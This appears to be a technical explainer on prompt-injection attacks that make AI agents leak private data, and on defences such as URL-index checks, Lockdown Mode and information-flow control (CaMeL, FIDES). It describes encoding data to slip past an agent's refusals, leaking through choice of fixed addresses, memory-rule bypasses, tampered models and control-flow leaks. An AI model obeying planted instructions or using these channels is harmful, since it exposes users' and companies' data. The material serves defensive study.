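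At first, the agent refused plain instructions to send personal data to an outside address. It also treated the address as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of opening it. ChatGPT displayed part of the agent's reasoning, which helped Radware's researchers work out what had stopped each attempt.

The last obstacle was that the agent would not put readable personal data into a web address. The attack worked reliably once the model encoded the data first. According to Radware, the software carrying out the request then received only what looked like a harmless string of characters. Radware could not inspect that software, but its explanation is consistent with the fact that encoding hides data from any filter that looks for it in recognizable form.

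Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI reports 50% for the same user request and a planted email with the same wording. They may have tested different versions, since Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable variant the day after its first report. The difference matters little to an attacker, who can send a second email.

Radware points out that a company's web gateway, the monitoring software on its laptops and its browser policies could not detect this theft, because the request came from OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT already restricted browser attacks by checking image addresses before displaying them, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open. OpenAI offers business customers records of which apps their staff use and what data they share, which help an investigator afterwards but don't stop the request.

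Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September, and Radware published its public notice, *ShadowLeak* (2025), on 18 September. Radware recommends removing invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers it more effective to monitor whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. Radware was recruiting testers for its own agent protection product at the time.

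### The Silent Egress experiment

Radware attacked one product, while Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a test system for *Silent Egress* in which they could repeat an attack hundreds of times and record every outgoing request. In networking, "egress" means traffic that leaves a system.

Their agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. Each run followed the same steps:

1. The user gives the agent a web address and asks for a summary of the page.
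2. The application fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input, which already contains a fake access key.
3. Instructions in the page tell the model to open another address with the key in it.
4. The model makes a tool call, and a server controlled by the researchers records the request.
5. The model writes its summary for the user.

The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, its main text, the text of its links, or its metadata (descriptive text that browsers don't display on the page). They also compared direct addresses with redirects, and sending the key in a single request with splitting it into four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The table combines direct addresses and redirects, which gave nearly the same results.

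| Location of the instructions | Request reached the attacker, key sent whole | Request reached the attacker, key sent in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Metadata | 58 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Title | 60 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Link text | 60 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

In total, a request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. This slightly overstates the number of thefts, because any request to that server counted, even one without the key. When the model was told to send the key whole, requests arrived in 99% of runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 97%.

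Splitting the key made the attack less reliable, because the model had to keep track of the pieces over several tool calls. But it also meant that a filter searching for the complete key would not find it in any single request.

### What a check on the reply would have caught

Lan and colleagues state that output-based safety checks fail to detect 95% of the successful attacks, but they did not run such a check. They counted an attack as silent if the key was absent from the final reply, so 95% is the share of successful attacks that a perfect search of the reply for the key would miss. A second model reading the reply might have noticed other signs, such as an odd remark about having verified a connection, but the experiment did not measure how often.

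The public competition with 272,000 injection attempts is better evidence on this point, because thousands of attacks got past a judge that checked the final reply for signs of an attack.

In the remaining 5%, or about 21 of the 423 runs, the key did appear in the reply, but the model wrote the reply after the request had gone out. A perfect filter on the reply would have detected these leaks but not prevented them.

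The claim that judging replies misses this kind of leak is therefore correct, mainly because the reply and the tool call are separate outputs. A model can write an accurate summary whatever it has put in the request, and no experiment is needed to show this.

Lan and colleagues also ran 120 tests with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the attacker's server. It had no address to send anything to, because the harmless pages didn't contain one for that server. They take the result as evidence that outgoing traffic is a very clear signal of an attack. However, a real monitor has no advance list of which servers belong to attackers. It has to pick out one bad request among the many that a working agent sends, and the experiment did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

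### Defences in the prompt and on the network

To compare defences, the researchers ran each one 30 times against the version of the attack that put the instructions in the main text, used a direct address and sent the key whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the model attempted a request | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Rule in the system prompt against obeying web pages | 20 | 20 |
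| Tags marking the page's text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Rule and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| Allowlist of sites | 30 | 0 |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Block on words such as "password" in the address | 7 | 0 |
| Block on random-looking text in the address | 0 | 0 |
| All of them | 0 | 0 |

The defences in the prompt rely on the model to comply, and here they often failed. The tags alone made no difference, and the gap between 20 and 17 runs is small enough to be chance. The model attempted a request every time, but the allowlist stopped them all because ordinary software checked each address against the list.

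The allowlist could hardly fail in that experiment, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's site that was clearly off the list. The attacks on Salesforce and Copilot succeeded through sites that were on their allowlists. Willison describes a similar case from January 2026 in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only certain sites. One of those was Anthropic's service for developers, where an attacker could have an account, so a planted instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

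The block on suspicious addresses is even weaker evidence. It rejected any address containing the word "collect", which appeared in the attacker's address. Lan and colleagues call this defence redirect detection, but the test used no redirects.

The results for the two filters that check the content of an address are hard to explain. These filters act after the model has written a request, so they shouldn't change how often it writes one, yet attempts fell from 30 to seven with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model disguised the key when the keyword filter did not trigger. If so, the disguised requests would have passed the filter and reached the attacker, but none did.

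The filter for random-looking text measures the entropy of each value in the address:

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the text made up of character *i*. Varied text scores higher than repetitive text. The filter blocks values longer than ten characters that score above 4. A text of *n* characters can score at most log<sub>2</sub> *n*, so the filter cannot block values of 16 characters or fewer, including the pieces of a split key. The 20-character key that Lan and colleagues give as an example scores about 3.85, so the filter would let it through too. The zero in the table therefore probably did not come from this filter detecting the key.

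The success rates are weak evidence about current products. Lan and colleagues describe their setup as favourable to the attacker, since the key was already in the model's input and the system prompt was minimal. But elsewhere they call the rates a lower bound, because they used simple instructions, and argue that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Recent tests suggest the opposite for the best models. For example, all 720 attempts against Claude failed. The more useful result is the difference between a rule in the prompt and a rule enforced by software, which doesn't depend on the model.

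### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI first responded to ShadowLeak with a rule enforced by software. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could then open an address only exactly as supplied, without adding anything to the end. This stopped the original attack because the model could no longer insert the employee's details, encoded or not.

OpenAI described a stricter check in January 2026. A program called a crawler records the addresses it finds on the public web, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the application looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. An address in the index was already public, so it is unlikely to contain the user's private data.

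Suppose somebody connects ChatGPT to a mailbox and asks it about the rules on sick pay. The government's page on sick pay is in the index, so the agent can open it. A planted instruction might make the model request an attacker's page with Daniel's salary at the end of the address. That address is not in the index, so the application either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

Unlike with other checks, encoding the salary doesn't help the attacker, because this check doesn't rely on recognizing private data. It also gives trusted sites no special treatment. If a form on Google's documents site stored text from its address, an address to which the model had added private text would still fail the check.

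The check makes browsing less convenient, because the index may not yet include a page published an hour ago and won't include most pages that a site generates for a particular search or user. The agent has to skip these pages or ask the user. When it asks, ChatGPT can show the user the information it would transmit, but an encoded salary looks like any other string of letters and digits.

OpenAI claims only that the check protects against leaks through the URL itself. The check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, and it protects only the features that use it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone once lacked OpenAI's earlier protection for images, and warns that some developers at a large company may not know that a safeguard exists.

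Data can also leave without the agent opening a page. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a route out of the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the route used domain-name lookups, like one of the attacks on Salesforce, and that OpenAI closed it on 20 February 2026. OpenAI had published its account of the address check about three weeks earlier. There is no evidence that anyone used the route maliciously.

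### What a choice of address can carry

Even if the model can't change an address, it can choose which one to open, and the choice carries information. Suppose an attacker's site has 32 pages that ChatGPT may open, and planted instructions assign a meaning to each. The attacker sees which page the agent requests. One free choice among 32 pages carries

log<sub>2</sub> 32 = 5 bits

and *k* choices among *M* pages carry *k* log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits. Any whole-pound salary up to £65,535 fits into 16 bits, so four requests are enough to send it. With 256 pages, each choice carries eight bits and two requests would do.

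Radware demonstrated this kind of leak in September 2025. Its planted email listed a fixed web address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these addresses without changing them, so the rule against changing addresses did not block them. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after it was reported.

Radware also got around a rule about ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat once it had used a connector, but it could use its memory first and a connector afterwards. Instructions in a shared file could therefore enter the memory and cause a leak in each later chat.

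The index makes such attacks harder because the crawler must already have found the attacker's pages. Embrace The Red notes that this is a modest obstacle, since an ordinary blog probably has enough pages in the index. It also notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the remaining leak.

Embrace The Red suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same page twice in a session, or answering repeat visits from a stored copy so that the site never sees them. This would limit long leaks more than short ones. With 32 pages and no repeats, the number of possible sequences of four visits is

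32 × 31 × 30 × 29 = 863,040

which is still far more than the 65,536 possible salaries. If the visits also reached the attacker in no reliable order, only 35,960 combinations of four pages would remain, and the attacker would need a fifth visit. Visiting all 32 pages in a chosen order would carry about 118 bits, nearly enough for a random key of 20 letters and digits. A limit on the number of pages per site would reduce the leak further, but a research agent often has good reason to read many pages on one site.

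Anthropic's Claude had a similar weakness. Its tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared in a page it had already read. Willison reported in July 2026 that the researcher Ayush Paul had used a series of links in such pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it reads. This closes the gap, but Claude can no longer move from a contents page to a chapter unless a search also returns the chapter.

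### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, is stricter than the address check. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says the setting is meant for users such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and that most people don't need it. OpenAI introduced it for organizations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June.

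In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. This should also prevent the model from leaking data through its choice of addresses, because an attacker can't see which stored copy it reads. Deep Research, the agent exploited in the ShadowLeak attack, is unavailable. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code written in its Canvas editor.

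Willison considers the approach sound because the limits don't depend on the judgment of a model that an attacker could also fool. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI seems to accept that the default leaves some risk, since it sells a stricter setting for high-risk users, though it would presumably reply that the address check protects ordinary users well enough.

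Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT considerably less useful. Search results may be old or missing, and a user who needs a long research report has to turn the mode off. OpenAI allows this for a single chat, but that chat is then unprotected. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

Connected apps are the largest remaining gap for organizations. On personal accounts, the setting blocks live connections and actions that conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available, since some work depends on them. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything unless the administrator is sure an attacker won't see the result. That advice would have ruled out writing to the support ticket in the Supabase demonstration, because the attacker could see it.

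### Settings and approvals that cover less than they seem to

A restriction protects a company only if it covers every tool that can send a request. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a setting that failed to cover one of these tools. Rovo, an AI agent in Atlassian's workplace software, can read a company's task lists and internal documents. An administrator could turn off web search for the whole organization. This removed the search tool but left the tool for opening search results, which accepted any address the model wrote.

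PromptArmor planted instructions in a file that a user uploaded while asking Rovo to organize some tasks. Rovo sent tasks and documents to PromptArmor's server without asking for approval, and a user who later reopened the chat saw only normal suggestions. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. It published its findings more than two months later, saying that Rovo was still vulnerable and Atlassian had stopped responding.

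An approval can also become out of date when the connector changes. For *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 (37%) changed. The 931 include many whose changes did not widen anyone's access, such as rewritten tool descriptions. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connector changes.

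Fewer changes clearly increased access. Connectors requested 86 new permissions, 16 of them for the finance company Brex. Twenty-one previously read-only connectors gained tools that create, edit or delete content, and some of these tools can send emails. A company that had approved one of these connectors as a harmless data source now had a possible route for sending data out.

Another 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's input, mostly to help the model use them properly. One set includes a request that the model send feedback to the connector's maker whenever a tool gives a wrong or incomplete result. PromptArmor notes that this feedback could include the user's sensitive data, leaking it without any attacker being involved.

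Companies can limit the effect of these changes by approving individual tools instead of whole connectors and keeping new tools switched off until somebody has reviewed them. This takes regular work, because Slack's connector alone grew from 14 tools to 32 in the six weeks. Reviewing tools also doesn't show what happens to data after it reaches the connector. In PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, 189 of 487 connectors appeared to use a second AI service to answer requests, so the data may pass to a company the customer never considered.

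In all these cases, the model itself is assumed to be sound, but Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, show that someone who tampers with an open model before distributing it can make it leak stored user data through ordinary-looking retrieval requests. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that even a tampered model can't send data to its maker if it runs on a company's own computers without network access.

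## Tracking where data came from: CaMeL and FIDES

OpenAI's check on web addresses works without recognizing private data, and information-flow control applies the same idea to everything an assistant does. The application labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and an ordinary program checks these labels before the assistant sends an email or changes a record.

Computer scientists have studied such labels since the 1970s. In 2025 two teams adapted them to language models that use tools. Google DeepMind and others designed CaMeL, and Microsoft designed FIDES.

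### CaMeL: a plan written in advance

The CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how the newer system works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in a restricted version of Python.
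2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools it names.
3. When a step involves making sense of untrusted text, such as finding an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and returns only a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records which data each new value came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy for that tool. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

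The planning model never reads the retrieved text, so a hidden instruction can't add a step to the plan. Willison's original design had this protection but lacked the labels, so an attacker could trick the second model into returning the wrong address, and the assistant would send a document there.

The split can also improve privacy. The second model's work is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it, and the company that runs the planning model would never receive the records.

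### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

In FIDES, the planning model chooses its next step after each tool call, as in most assistants. The system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.

When the assistant combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is. Only people who may read every part may read the result. If *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the permitted readers of two documents, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

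*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>

FIDES assumes that anything a model writes may depend on its whole input. A single untrusted email in the planner's input would therefore make all its later decisions untrusted. To avoid this, the application stores untrusted text separately and shows the planner only a name for it, such as `#email_1.body#`. The planner can pass that name to another tool or have the text processed by a second model that has no tools. The planner can also read the text itself, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

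FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls that answer can falsely report that an email contains a meeting request, but a single bit is too small to hold an address or an instruction. A company may therefore let the planner act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for tool calls. The first allows an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient already has permission to read it. A company can require both rules or accept either one, depending on the tool.

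### A customer record and a planted note

Suppose Sara, a sales manager, asks an assistant to send a customer's record to the colleague who handles renewals, whose address is in the notes. That colleague is Tom, but an outsider has used a web form to add a note saying that renewals have moved to a new address, which belongs to the outsider.

The planner's steps are to fetch the record, have the second model find the address, and email the record to that address. Because of the planted note, the second model returns the outsider's address. The labels are now as follows.

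| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract details | Trusted | Sara, Tom, Amir |
| Notes | Untrusted | Sara, Tom, Lena |
| Address found in the notes | Untrusted | Sara, Tom, Lena |
| Email containing the details and notes | Untrusted | Sara, Tom |

The company's policy allows an email if the assistant got the address from a trusted source or if the recipient is allowed to read the contents. This address came from the notes, and the outsider is not on the list of readers, so the application blocks the email or asks Sara. If the notes had contained only Tom's real address, the application would have sent the email without asking her. Under this policy, the planted note could at worst have caused the record to be sent to someone already allowed to read it.

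A text detector would have had little evidence that anything was wrong. The email's contents are the same whether it goes to Tom or to the outsider, so a search for personal data would flag the customer's phone number in both cases. A classifier that looks for planted instructions would have examined an ordinary sentence about a change of contact. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as from its content.

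A simple rule against emailing outside addresses would also have stopped this leak, but it would have kept Sara's team from writing to customers.

Labels can also prevent accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an assistant answering a user's emails reads one colleague's preview of the quarterly sales, then drafts a reply to another colleague who isn't allowed to see the figures. Only the user may read both emails, so the assistant can't send the reply on its own.

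### Results on AgentDojo

The designers of both systems tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and a Slack workspace. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and later versions have more than 900 of these tests. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacker's text is planted where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. A program then checks whether, for example, the assistant sent an email or transferred money.

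Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it, and the number of successful attacks in a separate test. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
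| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The label checks stopped every attack with either agent, and hiding untrusted text recovered some of the lost tasks. Even so, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden text.

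The zeros in the last column depend on accurate labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. The experiment therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether a company would label its data correctly.

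In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) quote a 67% completion rate from an early version of the CaMeL paper. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of the tasks with its policies off and 38% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 71% with them off and 38% with them on.

When Garby and colleagues attacked CaMeL, the attacks succeeded in five of 622 completed runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. Most of the resistance came from the fixed plan. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. For example, a plan to summarize recent transactions contains no payment for an attacker to redirect.

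In this test, the policies stopped the remaining attacks, fewer than 1%, but almost halved the number of tasks completed. A bank may still find this worthwhile, since one wrong payment can be expensive. The banking tasks are unusually hard for such systems because many require the agent to act on what it reads.

### Running costs and adaptive attackers

Both designs make extra model calls. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median task under CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with an unprotected agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, estimate that FIDES cost between 1.6 and 4.3 times as much as an ordinary agent with label checks, depending on the setting. The ordinary agent cost about one US cent or less per task, so the delay may matter more than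 the money. Tallam and Miller calculate that the second model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails one after another. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also describes the overhead as a practical obstacle when users need a quick answer.

AgentDojo's original attacks were fairly simple and did not adapt to the defence. This matters for defences that rely on a model's judgment. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted raised their success rate against such defences from near zero to more than 90%.

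Rewording an instruction should affect label checks less, because it doesn't change where the instruction came from. The same study found some support for this with Progent, which checks tool calls against rules. Attacks on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time at first and 2.6% when the attacker adapted, although the adaptive test had only three runs. As of June 2026, the researchers had not extended this test to CaMeL.

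### Approvals and tired users

An application can ask the user to approve a blocked action, which recovers many of the lost tasks. But the CaMeL paper acknowledges the risk of approval fatigue, in which users come to approve such requests out of habit.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated label checks because they compared a protected agent working unsupervised with an unprotected agent that isn't safe to run unsupervised. In practice, many products ask for approval before every consequential action. Labels can remove those requests for actions that already satisfy the rules.

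The PRUDENTIA agent adds two features to FIDES. The planner can see the labels and rules, so it can look for a plan that follows the rules. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted text before opening it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The last column is the total number of approvals needed for the tasks the agent completed.

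| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| PRUDENTIA | 73% | 80% | 7 |

This improvement is large but depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (43% versus 50%), and it cost roughly four to ten times as much as the ordinary agent with label checks.

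Kolluri and colleagues also assume that users always make the right decision. Vouching for a whole email is a bigger decision than approving one action, because the assistant then treats every instruction in the email as trusted. A user who vouches for an email without noticing a planted instruction may get fewer warnings than one who approves each action separately.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

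Some requests require the assistant to act on what it reads. For example, if a user writes "do the jobs in this email", the assistant can't plan the work until it opens the email. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks this way, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack. Most of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were ones its rules were meant to block.

A fixed plan is also awkward when the assistant operates a computer by clicking, because the plan must cover screens the assistant has not yet seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL wrote plans averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

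Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planner decide, before it reads anything, which untrusted data the task may use. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the plan can authorize the payment tool to accept the amount in that file. Randori first tests the plan on simulated data, so it can correct errors without real records influencing the plan.

Using GPT-5.2 and with its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the 16 banking tasks. This was twice CaMeL's rate, but the size of the gap is uncertain with so few tasks. In tests with three models, it resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks. Without advance authorization, its completion rate fell from 75% to 63% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

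Both successful attacks exploited the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. When Randori couldn't authorize untrusted data, it blocked this attack, but it also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file. The user had let whoever wrote the file decide what to pay, and a label can't show whether that was wise.

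Two similar systems, TACIT and TypeGuard, enforce their rules through the type checks of existing programming languages. According to Garby and colleagues, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across the four settings. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks in Slack, but enforcing its policies cut the number of completed tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

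### Who writes the labels and rules

Someone must decide which sources to trust, who may read each record and what each tool may do. The CaMeL paper lists this work as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is very uneasy about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller expect large organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend keeping shared rules in one place. They work for a security startup and report few measurements of their own.

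Software makers can supply some of the labels. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack in which a public bug report tells an agent to post a private file as a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file, but once the file's contents enter the planner's input, it treats all of that input as private and blocks the public comment.

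The framework treats data from an unlabelled source as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a source, it is left unprotected and the developer gets no error. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but cause more blocked actions and questions.

GitHub's connector can now attach labels to the data it returns. It marks content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is a reasonable starting point for source code but would be dangerous for customer records. A Salesforce lead is private, but a stranger may have written it. ForcedLeak and SalesBleed both began this way. GitHub's command-line agent has experimental support for checking the labels, but it doesn't yet cover all tools.

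Google Cloud uses a related method in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, from UMass, describes a check that compares proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. Such rules are easier to write than code, but applying them requires interpreting language, so the check is probably less certain than comparing two lists of readers.

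### Leaks through control flow

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose an assistant runs this program:

1. Set A and B to "yes".
2. If Daniel earns more than £50,000, set A to "no".
3. If A is "yes", set B to "no".
4. If B is "yes", send an outsider an empty email.

If Daniel earns more than £50,000, A becomes "no", the program skips the change in step 3, and the email goes out. Otherwise B becomes "no" and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether Daniel earns more than £50,000, even though the email contains nothing.

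Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses this kind of leak. CaMeL adds the secret label to a value only when the program changes that value in a step that depends on the secret. When Daniel earns more than £50,000, the program never changes B, so B never gets the label. They also found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text.

CaMeL can also leak data through retries. It tries again when a plan fails, but it doesn't track labels from one attempt to the next. If a policy blocks an attempt only when a secret meets some condition, the failure reveals one bit of information about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Players in the 2024 capture-the-flag competition learned about secrets from blocked replies in a similar way.

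Tallam and Miller point out that loops and timing can also leak data. If a plan opened a web page once for every £1,000 of Daniel's salary, the page's owner could count 52 visits and infer that he earns about £52,000. They recommend limiting such loops or combining the visits into one request.

These leaks are harder to exploit than a planted address. CaMeL's planner doesn't read the attacker's text, so an outsider can't simply get it to write the four-step program. The leaks matter mainly because CaMeL's supporters say it offers strong guarantees, which have to cover unlikely programs too.

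Costa and colleagues accept some leakage of this kind in FIDES. It stops secrets from flowing directly into a public action, but an observer can still infer information from the order of tool calls. They argue that preventing both would rule out almost any public action after the assistant has read a secret. Garby and colleagues show that stricter tracking can be more practical than this suggests. They give a computer-checked proof that their programming language tracks labels correctly through branches and loops. Their guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes, and it depends on the labels being correct.

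### Text that the labels allow

Both CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's request. In SearchLeak, an attacker's link replaced the employee's question with instructions, so either system would have treated those instructions as the employee's own. Both systems also assume that tools are trustworthy, so neither protects against a connector that secretly forwards what it receives.

Replies shown to the user can also leak data. Costa and colleagues treated them as harmless and checked only tool calls, but in EchoLeak the data left through an image in a reply. Microsoft now suggests treating links to unapproved sites as a public channel, so that the application would check the labels before displaying the links.

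Labels also don't show whether a text is true or acceptable. An email can instruct the second model to return an empty summary, and FIDES may send that summary to the right person. The labels wouldn't stop an assistant from giving weapon instructions to someone on the list of readers either, so a subject classifier has to check for those.

A planted instruction can also work through the user, who may forward a file to an outsider after the assistant accurately summarizes a document that asks for it. Tallam and Miller propose scanning each reply for suspicious addresses and instructions before displaying it. The scan would again have to rely on wording to distinguish a planted request from ordinary office correspondence.
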